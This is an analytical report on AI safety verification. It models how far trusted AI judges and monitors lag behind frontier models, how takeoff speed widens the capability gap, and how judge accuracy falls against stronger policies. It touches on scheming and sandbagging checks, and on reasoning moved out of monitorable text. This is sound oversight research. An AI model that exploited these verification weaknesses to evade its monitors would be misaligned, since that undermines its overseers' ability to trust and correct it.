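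Strict order is therefore one premise that would make the simple argument valid, and it matters more when releases come faster. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 14 models from OpenAI between January and 18 November 2026, about one every three weeks. A single team that had to check all of them in order, including the small ones, would fall almost 0.9 months further behind each month.

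Queueing theorists usually leave this situation out. Talak and colleagues, for example, analyse first-come-first-served lines only when arrivals are slower than service, because otherwise the line never reaches a steady state. But even when V is slightly below R, irregular timing can cause a long lag. Yates and colleagues give a formula for a line in which both arrivals and service times are highly random. If V averages 90% of R, the average age is about ten times V, compared with about 1.6 times V on a perfectly regular schedule. AI releases are surely more regular than the formula assumes, but a developer that insists on first-come-first-served order should still leave its team plenty of slack.

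The developer could also slow down its releases. OpenAI delayed parts of its Astra model's release by several weeks to build and test stronger protections, Rediff reports, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had been "slowing things as needed" for later models. A delay of weeks would help only a little. Stretching R from three months to four cuts the growth of the lag from half a month per month to a third of a month per month. The lag stops growing only when R reaches six months.

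#### When order would be required

A developer doesn't need a trusted judge from every generation to grade the newest model, so it would normally skip some generations. But if each trusted model helps to verify the next, the developer has a reason to verify them in order. Checks for sandbagging already depend on the scores of older trusted models, and Anthropic's argument that trust carries over between similar models weakens as the gap between them grows.

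A second team doesn't help if work on each model can't start until the previous one has passed. But verification may depend less on the previous model than that. If a trusted model can help to verify a model two generations newer, the developer can skip every other release, and with these numbers the lag returns to six to nine months. Or the developer may need the previous model only for the last two months of each check. It can then do the first four months of work on several models at once, and a new model passes every three months with a constant lag of six. So the lag grows only if the work that has to wait for the previous model takes longer than R.

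Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* raises a more demanding reason for order. It considers handing AI systems virtually all the work of developing their more capable successors and keeping those successors aligned. This would go well only if the systems weren't scheming, so each generation would have to earn trust before it worked on the next. But a developer that followed this plan strictly wouldn't have a growing lag, because the next model couldn't come out until the previous one had passed, making R at least as long as V. The lag would grow only relative to the frontier of someone else, such as a competitor who didn't wait.

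### Case 4: verification gets slower

The lag can also grow without any queue. Suppose the developer checks everything in parallel, but each new model takes longer to verify than the last, perhaps because models get better at recognising tests. A model released in month *s* takes

V(*s*) = V₀ + *ks*

months to verify, where V₀ is the time for a model released in month 0 and *k* is the rate at which that time increases. To keep the algebra simple, assume that releases are so frequent that the frontier model is always brand new.

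A model released in month *s* passes in month *s* + V₀ + *ks*. At month *t*, the newest trusted judge is the one that is passing just then, so *t* = *s*(1 + *k*) + V₀, which gives *s* = (*t* − V₀)/(1 + *k*). The lag is *t* − *s*, or

L = (V₀ + *kt*)/(1 + *k*).

For example, V₀ = 3 months and *k* = 0.25 would fit a developer that releases a model every three months and needs about three weeks longer to verify each one than the last. The lag starts at 3/1.25 = 2.4 months and reaches (3 + 6)/1.25 = 7.2 months after two years. A model released at that point will take nine months to verify. The lag understates the current verification time because it reflects a judge released when verification was faster.

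The lag grows by *k*/(1 + *k*) months per month, which is 0.2 here. It always grows by less than a month per month, however large *k* is, because some models always pass eventually. But *k* may depend on the pace of releases. If each model adds three weeks to verification time and models arrive every seven weeks, *k* is about 0.43 and the lag grows by about 0.3 months per month. If better tools make verification faster, *k* is negative and the lag shrinks. With V₀ = 6 and *k* = −0.1, it falls from 6.7 months to four over two years.

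Verification time might also jump once and then stay constant. Reports in September 2026 suggested that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that moves some of the model's reasoning out of readable text and into internal computations. Several researchers worried that this makes it harder to verify what the model is doing and why, although OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was trying to preserve its ability to monitor the model's written reasoning. If a change like that raised V from six months to nine for every later model, the lag would rise from six months to nine and then stop rising, because the lag keeps growing only if verification keeps getting harder.

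### Case 5: a capability ceiling

If a model can be trusted as a judge only when its capabilities are below a fixed ceiling, the last model below that ceiling remains the judge permanently, and its lag behind the frontier grows by one month every month.

Suppose the developer checks its models in parallel with R = 3 and V = 6, and the month-12 model is the last one below the ceiling. That model passes at month 18, with the usual lag of six months. The lag then grows to nine months at month 21, 12 at month 24 and 24 at month 36. An outsider who saw only the dates on which models passed would notice nothing unusual until month 21, when the month-15 model did not pass as expected, and by then two newer models would have come out.

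If the ceiling rises half as fast as frontier capability, the lag grows by about half a month per month. The team that verifies in order falls behind at the same rate, but for a different reason. Hiring a second team would fix the queue but not the ceiling.

A fixed ceiling does have a practical advantage, because the developer knows its future judge in advance. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* points out that if the best trusted models stay close to today's level, practising with today's models is especially useful. A developer could spend years learning where such a judge makes mistakes.

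### Failed verification and withdrawn trust

The figures so far assume that every model below the ceiling passes its check. If a third of them fail instead, independently of one another, the average lag rises from six months to 7.5 with parallel checks, and from 7.5 months to 10.5 with one team that takes the newest model next. Each failure delays the single team by a whole six-month check, whereas with parallel checks another model finishes only three months later. In general, if a share *f* of checks fail, the average lag increases by R*f*/(1 − *f*) with parallel checks and by V*f*/(1 − *f*) with one team.

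*Age-of-Information in the Presence of Error* (2016) finds a similar problem in networks. Systems that keep only some of their updates can perform badly when transmissions fail, because they have too little left to deliver. A system that sends the newest update first but keeps the older ones in reserve does much better. A developer could likewise keep a half-finished check of an older model in reserve in case the check of the newest model fails.

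After a failure, the developer might retrain the model and check it again. *On the Age of Information in Single-Server Queues with Aged Updates* (2025) notes that when a transmission fails, the receiver gets nothing new and the update is older by the time it arrives. If the month-0 model fails at month 6 and passes a full second check at month 12, the developer gets a year-old judge. Switching to the month-6 model could have produced a six-month-old judge on the same day. Retrying makes sense only if the second check is much shorter or much more likely to succeed.

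Verifiers can also choose between quick checks and thorough ones. *Battle between Rate and Error in Minimizing Age of Information* (2020) studies a similar choice in networks, between fast, unreliable transmissions and slow, reliable ones. Suppose a single team can use either a six-month check that is always conclusive or a three-month check that is inconclusive half of the time. The average lag is 7.5 months with the thorough check and six with the quick one. The thorough check gives a shorter lag only if more than 60% of the quick check's results are inconclusive. But a failed transmission only loses a message, whereas the worst failure in verification is to trust a model that is scheming. If the quick check made that more likely, the shorter lag would be of little benefit.

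Overseers can also withdraw trust from a model that has already passed. They must then go back to an earlier model as the judge, and the lag grows by the time between the two models' releases. With parallel checks, the lag grows by three months until the next model passes. With one team that takes the newest model next, it grows by six months, because the team skipped the model in between. Under a fixed ceiling, the increase is permanent because no newer model will pass to replace the one that was lost.

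The damage is worse when the problem lies in the verification method, because several models may lose their trusted status at once. One mistake can affect more than one generation, as Anthropic's reward-code error did in the training of both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Suppose a developer with parallel checks finds a flaw at month 24 in the audit it has used for every model since month 9. Its judge goes from the month-18 model back to the month-6 model, and the lag jumps from six months to 18. If the developer immediately restarts the checks with a corrected audit, the lag reaches 21 months at month 27 and returns to six at month 30. A single team that started on the newest model at month 24 would recover just as quickly, but a team that checked models strictly in order would never make up the lost time.

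All of this assumes that the earlier judge is still available. A company can keep its own old models, but anyone who rents a judge from another company depends on that company's retirement dates. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic has committed to keeping Claude Fable 5.2 available only until 9 November 2027, a year after its release. A judge 15 months behind, like the one in the in-order case after two years, might no longer be available to outside users.

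### How to tell the cases apart

A single reading of the lag doesn't show which case a developer is in. At month 9, one team has a lag of nine months whether or not it skips models. The difference shows only at month 12, when the next judge is the month-6 model if the team skips models and the month-3 model if it doesn't. To tell all five cases apart, an observer would need to know when each model came out, when its check started and ended, and whether it passed. The table assumes no failures and uses the numbers from each case above.

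| Case | Lag at month 24 | Long-run trend | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Parallel checks | 6 months | Constant, averaging V | Every model passes about V months after its release |
| 2. One team, newest first | 6 months, rising to 9 before the next pass | Cycles between about V and 2V | The team never checks some models, and the rest pass at about the same age |
| 3. One team, in order | 15 months | Grows by 1 − R/V per month | Checks take the same time, but models wait longer and longer for them to start |
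| 4. Slower verification | 7.2 months | Grows by *k*/(1 + *k*) per month | Checks start on release day but take longer and longer |
| 5. Fixed capability ceiling | 12 months | Grows by 1 month per month | Checks finish on time, but no model released after a certain date passes |

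## How takeoff speed turns months of lag into a capability gap

A six-month-old judge may be almost as capable as the frontier policy or far behind it, depending on how much the frontier improved in those six months. If *g*(*s*) is the growth rate of frontier capability at time *s*, the gap at time *t* is the growth summed over the last L months:

gap = ∫ *g*(*s*) d*s*, from *s* = *t* − L to *s* = *t*.

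Under steady growth, the gap is *g*L, the growth rate times the lag. If growth is speeding up, multiplying the lag by today's growth rate overestimates the gap, because growth was slower when the judge came out. Using that earlier rate underestimates it.

Takeoff speed determines *g*. People who expect a fast takeoff think *g* will rise steeply once AI does much of AI research. In that case, the gap can grow even if the lag stays at six months.

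### Measuring the growth rate

The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on nearly 40 benchmarks and is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year (90% range 13 to 18) afterwards. The 14 points a year cited earlier is a later estimate that starts from the first reasoning models.

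METR measures a model's time horizon in human working time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter because it demands more reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the doubling time in 2024 at possibly four months. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks and got a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

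The index rises by a number of points each year and the horizon by a multiple, so Epoch AI compares their trends using the logarithm of the horizon, which turns repeated doubling into a roughly straight line. One doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 5 index points, both at 8 points a year with a seven-month doubling time and at 15 points a year with a four-month doubling time. This match gives some support to the broad trend, but it doesn't hold for individual models.

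For example, METR's original estimates, which Epoch reproduces, gave OpenAI's o1 a horizon of 39 minutes and GPT-5 one of 137 minutes. The horizon grew by a factor of 3.5 in less than eight months, and the index rose by 7 points. Claude Opus 4.5 came out about seven months after o3, and its horizon was 3.2 times as long (289 minutes against 91), but it scored only 3 points higher on the index. If o3 judged Opus 4.5, the gap between them would therefore be large in horizon but small on the index.

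### Why neither measure is a measure of judging

A developer choosing a judge wants to know how well it grades, but both measures mostly reflect how well a model does the work itself. The two abilities are probably fairly strongly related, because it's hard to spot an error in a proof you can't follow, but the relationship may vary by field. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on the index, but Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it trailed Fable 5.1 by three points on software benchmarks. If Fable 5.1 were the trusted judge, the overall gap would suggest that it was a slightly weak one, even though it might be the stronger of the two at grading code.

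The lag in months can also depend on the field. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four months on average on the general index, but by six to seven months on cybersecurity.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic objection to treating index points as distances. It argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, meaning one where each extra unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree on a thermometer always represents the same change in temperature. If that's right, a 10-point gap between 150 and 160 might reduce a judge's accuracy far more or far less than one between 160 and 170, though the index could still rank the models correctly. This is a good reason to read the point values below only as positions on Epoch's scale.

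Horizon ratios have the same problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the increase from GPT-4's horizon of about 5 minutes to o1's was within the easier range. A judge with a tenth of the policy's horizon may therefore have been closer to the policy in capability in 2024 than a judge with the same ratio would be now.

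The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in them as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Estimates of the gap are less affected by such errors, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out of the ratio between two models. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would create a bias that doesn't cancel.

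METR's November 2026 update is the most directly relevant to judges. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of them, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That task is close to what a judge does when answers can't be checked automatically, and the result suggests that a model can have a very long time horizon on software tasks and still be a mediocre judge of arguments.

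In early tests, METR found that the ratio between an agent's time horizon and its monitor's seems to predict whether the monitor catches the agent.

### The gap under steady growth

If the index rises by 15 points a year, a six-month lag produces a gap of 7.5 points. The policy's time horizon is 2^(L/D) times the judge's, where L is the lag and D is the doubling time. The table converts several lags into this ratio using each of METR's doubling times.

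| Lag | Index gap at 15 points a year | Horizon ratio, 7-month doubling | Horizon ratio, 4-month doubling | Horizon ratio, 89-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.8 points | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 7.5 points | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 12 months | 15 points | 3.3 | 8 | 17 |
| 24 months | 30 points | 11 | 64 | about 290 |

The choice among METR's doubling-time estimates makes little difference to the capability gap when a judge is three months behind the frontier, but a very large difference when it is two years behind. The choice therefore matters more to a developer whose judge is stuck below a capability ceiling, because that judge falls another month behind every month and the ratio of frontier capability to judge capability grows exponentially with the lag.

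Actual releases scatter widely around the steady rate. The table below treats one record-setting model as the newest trusted judge and another, released about six months later, as the policy. The scores and dates come from Epoch AI, and the differences are this report's own calculations.

| Judge | Policy | Lag (months) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | o3-pro | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| o3 | GPT-5 Pro | 5.7 | 3.2 |
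| o3-pro | GPT-5.2 Pro | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.5 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | 5.9 | 7.4 |

The average gap is 6.8 points, about what a steady 14 points a year would give. This match doesn't independently confirm the trend, because Epoch fitted it to these same models. The spread is more informative, since the largest gap is three and a half times the smallest even though the lags are nearly the same. GPT-5 Pro is an especially weak judge here because it barely improved on GPT-5, and the frontier then moved quickly. Some of the spread is also measurement error, as Epoch's 90% interval for o3-pro alone runs from 146 to 151.

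The newest record is further from the trend. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous high, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch's straight-line trend, extended to that week, predicts about 168, and 174 is at the top of its 90% prediction interval. If the trusted judge had been Claude Fable 5, released five months earlier, the gap would have been about 11.5 points, roughly twice what steady growth implies. Epoch had just changed how it calculates scores, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes, but the change moved scores by only about a point on average. Bogaart and colleagues point out that this is a single data point. One model at the edge of a 90% interval could be normal variation or the start of an acceleration.

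### When growth accelerates

The mildest kind of acceleration is a single jump in growth. Suppose growth rises from 15 to 30 points a year and stays there, while the lag stays at six months. The gap doesn't double immediately, because at first most of those six months fall in the slower period. It grows from 7.5 points to 11.25 after three months, then levels off at 15 after six. A developer that measured its gap shortly after the jump would underestimate how large it was about to become.

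The growth rate could also keep doubling at regular intervals, and the gap from a fixed lag would double with it. If *g* is now 30 points a year and doubles every year, a six-month lag means a gap of 12.7 points today and 25 points next year. Epoch's analysis of the index found a break in 2024, but that doesn't exclude this pattern, because the analysis compared one straight line with two joined at a breakpoint and left smooth exponential growth for later.

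In the most extreme case, better models speed up the research that produces still better models. Suppose that every gain of *a* points multiplies the growth rate by *e*, about 2.7. Then the growth rate itself rises at the rate *g*²/*a*, and the solution is

*g* = *a*/(T − *t*),

where T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Summing this over the last L months gives

gap = *a* · ln((T − *t* + L)/(T − *t*)).

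The fraction inside the logarithm is today's growth rate divided by the growth rate when the judge came out. So if the growth rate has doubled since then, the gap is *a* · ln 2, or about 0.69*a*, however long the doubling took.

Suppose growth is 15 points a year two years before T, which makes *a* equal to 30 points. The last column shows the longest lag that would keep the gap to 7.5 points, its size under steady growth.

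| Months before T | Growth rate (points a year) | Gap with a six-month lag | Same gap if *a* = 30 | Lag that keeps the gap at 7.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 15 | 0.22*a* | 6.7 points | 6.8 months |
| 12 | 30 | 0.41*a* | 12 points | 3.4 months |
| 6 | 60 | 0.69*a* | 21 points | 1.7 months |
| 1 | 360 | 1.95*a* | 58 points | 9 days |

Two years before T, the gap is slightly smaller in the accelerating case than in the steady one, at 6.7 points instead of 7.5. A developer looking only at its current gap would have no warning of how much it will grow. One month before T, the gap is 58 points, a little more than the distance from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, even though the judge is still only six months old.

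The infinite growth in the last row shouldn't be taken literally, because experiments take time and computing power even if the researchers are machines. The formula is useful for the years and months before such limits take over. It also assumes that each further speed-up takes the same number of points, and much of the argument about takeoff is about this assumption. If speed-ups get harder as research gets harder, growth can accelerate for a while without heading towards any T, and the gap would look more like the one-off jump or the yearly doubling.

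### How fast verification would have to become

To keep the gap constant, a developer has to shorten the lag as growth speeds up. In the accelerating case, L has to stay a fixed multiple of T − *t*. Since *g* is *a* divided by T − *t*, this means keeping *g*L constant, so the lag has to halve whenever the growth rate doubles. If the developer checks its models in parallel, the average lag equals the verification time V, so V has to halve too.

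The rule is exact when *g* is constant. For other growth paths it is approximate, and it works well when growth changes little within a single lag. The rule can be checked for any path by tracking the judge's release date. If the frontier is now moving twice as fast as when the current judge came out, the release date of the newest trusted judge has to advance by two months every month to keep the gap from growing. If a developer approves only one month of releases each month, its gap will grow even though its lag stays constant.

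Some parts of verification can't be shortened this way, such as the clean record described earlier, which takes five months after release. Six months before T, with *a* at 30, a judge five months behind would trail by about 18 points even if audits took no time. An overseer would have to accept either less evidence from use or a larger gap, unless AI could improve the other evidence enough that the record no longer mattered.

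A slow schedule can also make the gap larger than an estimate based on the lag between releases. Developers use judges during training, before a model comes out, and they may keep their best models internal for some time. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If the model in training is two months ahead of the newest release, the gap is 2.5 points larger if models improve by 15 points a year, and 5 points larger if they improve by 30.

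### Gradual and sudden takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the economy, somebody will build a slightly worse one that already has large effects. His scenario is gradual only compared with other forecasts of takeoff, since an economy that doubles in four years would grow several times faster than today's.

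Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, argued for a much more sudden takeoff. He thought an AI that could improve itself might go from unimpressive to overwhelming in a short time, and pointed out that modest differences between human and chimpanzee brains had produced an enormous difference in what the two species can do. Some of the debate's vocabulary comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. By those definitions, even Christiano's gradual takeoff is probably moderate.

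These positions don't translate directly into a value of *g*. Christiano's definition concerns economic output, which may trail capability by years because companies take time to adopt new tools. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* comes closer, noting that in some economic models, many years of progress at the current rate take only months once AI agents automate AI research. If three years of such progress took six months, a judge with a six-month lag would trail by 45 index points.

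The dispute over whether takeoff will be smooth matters as much for judges as the dispute over its speed. In a smooth takeoff, there is always a model slightly weaker than the newest one, so a developer can in principle shrink the gap by verifying faster. But if a single release jumps by 40 points, the best possible trusted judge on release day is the previous model, so the gap is at least 40 points however fast verification is. It stays that large until the new model passes verification.

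Releases so far fit Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. Among the reasoning models in Epoch's table, the largest step from one record-setter to the next is 6 points, from o1-mini to o1, and it took three months. Fable 5.2's 5-point step is among the bigger ones. But this is weak evidence against a later jump, because Yudkowsky's argument was about AI that does most of its own improvement, and at Anthropic people still direct that work.

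### Evidence from 2026

By September 2026 several prominent people thought the acceleration had begun or soon would. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, was starting across the industry. A paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others the same month cited tentative extrapolations in which, by the middle of 2028, AI could automate research projects that last months. Anthropic, however, had found no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI in its own data.

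METR spent 11 weeks investigating at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and published its report on 5 November. It had access to data about training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It attributed around 80% of it to the use of AI, but called that share very uncertain.

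This is the best evidence so far for a rising *g*, and it conflicts less with Anthropic's earlier finding than it seems to. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old value, just short of a doubling. Public forecasts had been lower. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and concludes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

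That extrapolation relies heavily on one measurement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. A twelvefold gain for individuals alongside a twofold gain for the company also suggests that something else is limiting progress. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times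 during the investigation.

The estimate also depends heavily on the unreleased models. With public models alone, it was about 1.7 times, and one could still have described the data as a single jump with the introduction of Claude Mythos followed by growth at the old rate. A single jump and a continuing acceleration would affect a trusted judge very differently, because after a jump the gap eventually goes back to growing or shrinking with the lag alone.

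Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks people read too much into benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares forecasts with OpenAI and Google data on how staff use AI in their own work. He finds that the horizon on real research tasks is much shorter than METR's chart implies. More importantly for the gap, he finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than predicted by either an extrapolation of METR's chart or AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid takeoff. *Against the METR graph*, published by Transformer, notes that the group behind AI 2027 has called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. A failure of the benchmark would therefore undermine the scenario too.

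Naam's claim about the level of the horizon is easier to accept than the conclusion he draws from it. If the benchmark always overstates horizons by a factor of five, the ratio between the judge's horizon and the policy's is still exactly right, because the error cancels. His evidence on growth does matter, but it covers only about four months. By his account, the detailed data come mostly from OpenAI, while METR's evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, so Naam and METR could each be right about the company their evidence comes from.

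Other tests support his broader point that models are weaker on messy work. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work and concluded that they couldn't yet automate that work. But these tests measure what models can do now, not how fast they're improving. OpenAI's horizon on real tasks could be short now and still double every few months later on.

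A developer planning for the next year should probably expect six months of lag to create a gap of more than 7.5 index points. If METR's central estimate of the speed-up applied to the whole frontier, the gap would be about 15 points, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times would put it between about 10 and 22. Applying one company's speed-up to every developer is a guess. But that company is near the frontier, and a developer that grades its own unreleased models cares mainly about its own pace.

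### When the need for safety work peaks

The need for safety work, including verification, will arguably be greatest relative to the effort spent on capabilities in the middle of a takeoff. Early systems of roughly human ability have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, because people still control far more resources and can watch for an AI that tries to gain power inside a company. Much later, strongly superintelligent systems would be extremely dangerous if misaligned, but by then researchers, with AI doing much of the work, may have found reliable ways to build safe ones. The mildly or moderately superintelligent systems in between would be dangerous enough to matter and still poorly understood.

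Automation is also likely to be most uneven in the middle period. AI may have automated some fields of research to a superhuman level and barely automated others. Capabilities research has an advantage over safety research, though safety could in principle get ahead. Capabilities researchers can measure success with a benchmark and train AI to raise the score, while progress in safety often depends on judgement about questions that nobody can test yet.

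For a trusted judge, this would mean *g* rises first and V falls later. Suppose growth rises from 15 to 60 points a year, and a year later verification time falls from six months to one and a half. The gap starts at 7.5 points, climbs to 30 within six months, and stays there until verification catches up, then returns to 7.5. By this measure, the end of the takeoff looks as safe as the beginning, but in between the developer would be grading the most dangerous models it had built so far with a judge up to four times further behind than usual.

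METR's results on judgement tasks make that order of events somewhat more likely. Models already speed up work with checkable answers, including much of the work of improving models, but they can't yet design an evaluation that METR's staff would use. If that difference persists, AI will raise the growth rate well before it can shorten verification much. The argument could fail if safety is easier to automate than it looks, or if a new kind of AI makes the lessons from earlier systems useless and pushes the peak much later.

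## How judge accuracy falls as the gap widens

On the estimates above, a six-month-old trusted judge trails the frontier by roughly 7.5 to 15 points on Epoch's index. Index points don't convert directly into grading accuracy, so finding out how many mistakes such a judge would miss requires experiments.

A wider gap can make a judge less accurate in two ways. The judge may be unable to solve the problems the policy is working on, so it has no reliable answer to compare with. The policy's mistakes may also be harder to see, even on problems the judge can solve. If a developer keeps the same judge and the same problems while its policy improves, only the mistakes change. But developers usually give stronger models harder work, so both effects often occur together.

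*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) measures the two effects most thoroughly. It tests 15 models (GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters), each as both a policy and a judge. The problems come from 12 benchmarks: eight in mathematics (2,347 problems), one in college-level knowledge (1,196), and three in ordinary-language reasoning (901). Every model answered every problem 64 times. A problem's difficulty score is the average share of correct answers across models, so a score of 0.2 means the models solved it about a fifth of the time.

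Each judge saw a problem and one answer to it, without the correct answer. It wrote out its reasoning and then gave a verdict of correct or incorrect. From these verdicts Zhou and colleagues calculated the TPR (the share of correct answers accepted), the TNR (the share of wrong answers rejected) and the average of the two:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR)/2.

Balanced accuracy matters because plain accuracy overstates how well a lenient judge performs. If a policy is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer is 90% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as chance.

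### When the judge can't solve the problem

On harder problems, the judges rejected more correct answers. Their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty.

Judges seem to make mistakes because they tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one of each colour, in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The chance that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3, because two of the six balls then in Bob's bag share a colour. A small Qwen model got this right. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, decided the answer was 1/5 and marked the small model wrong.

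To see how common this was, Zhou and colleagues had another model read GPT-4o's judgments. In 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o had rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, the second model found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution. If the second model was reliable, faulty solutions explain a large minority of these rejections.

A judge that solves the problem itself and compares answers can even score below chance. If a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct answer. It also accepts about half of the wrong answers, because the policy picked the same wrong option. Its balanced accuracy is then 25%. Zhou and colleagues saw scores below 50% on the hardest language-reasoning problems and explain them this way.

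A judge with this weakness is too strict. In training, it would withhold reward from correct answers to the hardest problems, where the developer presumably most wants the policy to improve.

### When mistakes are harder to see

Judges became too lenient as policies got stronger. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Problem difficulty doesn't explain the drop, because Zhou and colleagues compared wrong answers to the same problems, using only problems that every model had got wrong at least once. Judges also accepted slightly more of the correct answers as policies improved.

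The pattern held in all three subject areas and for nearly all the judges. It also held for a model with 235 billion parameters and for two other prompts, one of which told the judge to solve the problem first. Two judges that reason at length before answering showed the same pattern, although their TNR apparently fell less.

Weak models often make mistakes that a judge can spot without solving the problem. Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the chance that two numbers, each picked at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. It correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then contradicted this by counting that case as even, and answered 100% instead of 13/18. Strong models are more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer. When a model checked nearly 99,000 wrong answers for contradictions, basic arithmetic errors and missing conclusions, it found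 fewer of them in answers from more capable models.

Errors in a benchmark's official answers may also explain some of the fall. If the official answer is wrong, a strong model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong, and so is a judge that accepts its answer. Such cases would make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent mistakes than of a weak model's. The shortage of obvious slips doesn't rule this out, because correct answers would contain few slips too. But wrong official answers can't plausibly explain the whole drop from 68% to 17%, because about three quarters of Qwen3-32B's supposed mistakes on these problems would have to be correct.

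Fewer errors may get past the judge even as its TNR falls, because a stronger policy makes fewer errors. If the weaker policy gets 50 of 100 answers wrong and the stronger one 10, then at the measured rates the judge misses 16 of the weaker policy's errors and about 8 of the stronger one's. The developer would see fewer bad answers and might think the judge was working better, although it now catches fewer than 2 of 10 errors instead of 34 of 50. If the stronger policy is then given harder work and gets more than 19 in 100 answers wrong, more errors get through than the weaker policy's 16.

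### How much of the fall is leniency

A judge might accept more wrong answers because it can no longer tell them from correct ones. Or all of the policy's answers might look better to it, so more of them meet the same pass mark. The second problem is easier to fix, because the developer can raise the pass mark.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives some evidence for the second explanation. It examined 19 reward models, which give each answer a numerical score. A stronger policy's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often than a weaker policy's. The difference disappeared once the researchers reset the threshold to accept the same share of correct answers from each policy. The stronger policy's scores had all shifted upwards, but the reward models could still separate its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as they could for the weaker policy.

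Some of what Zhou and colleagues found may be the same kind of shift, since the TPR rose while the TNR fell. But their judges gave only a verdict, so there was no threshold to reset. Even with numerical scores, a developer has to know which of the new policy's answers are correct to choose a new threshold, and this may be difficult on the tasks where it needs a judge.

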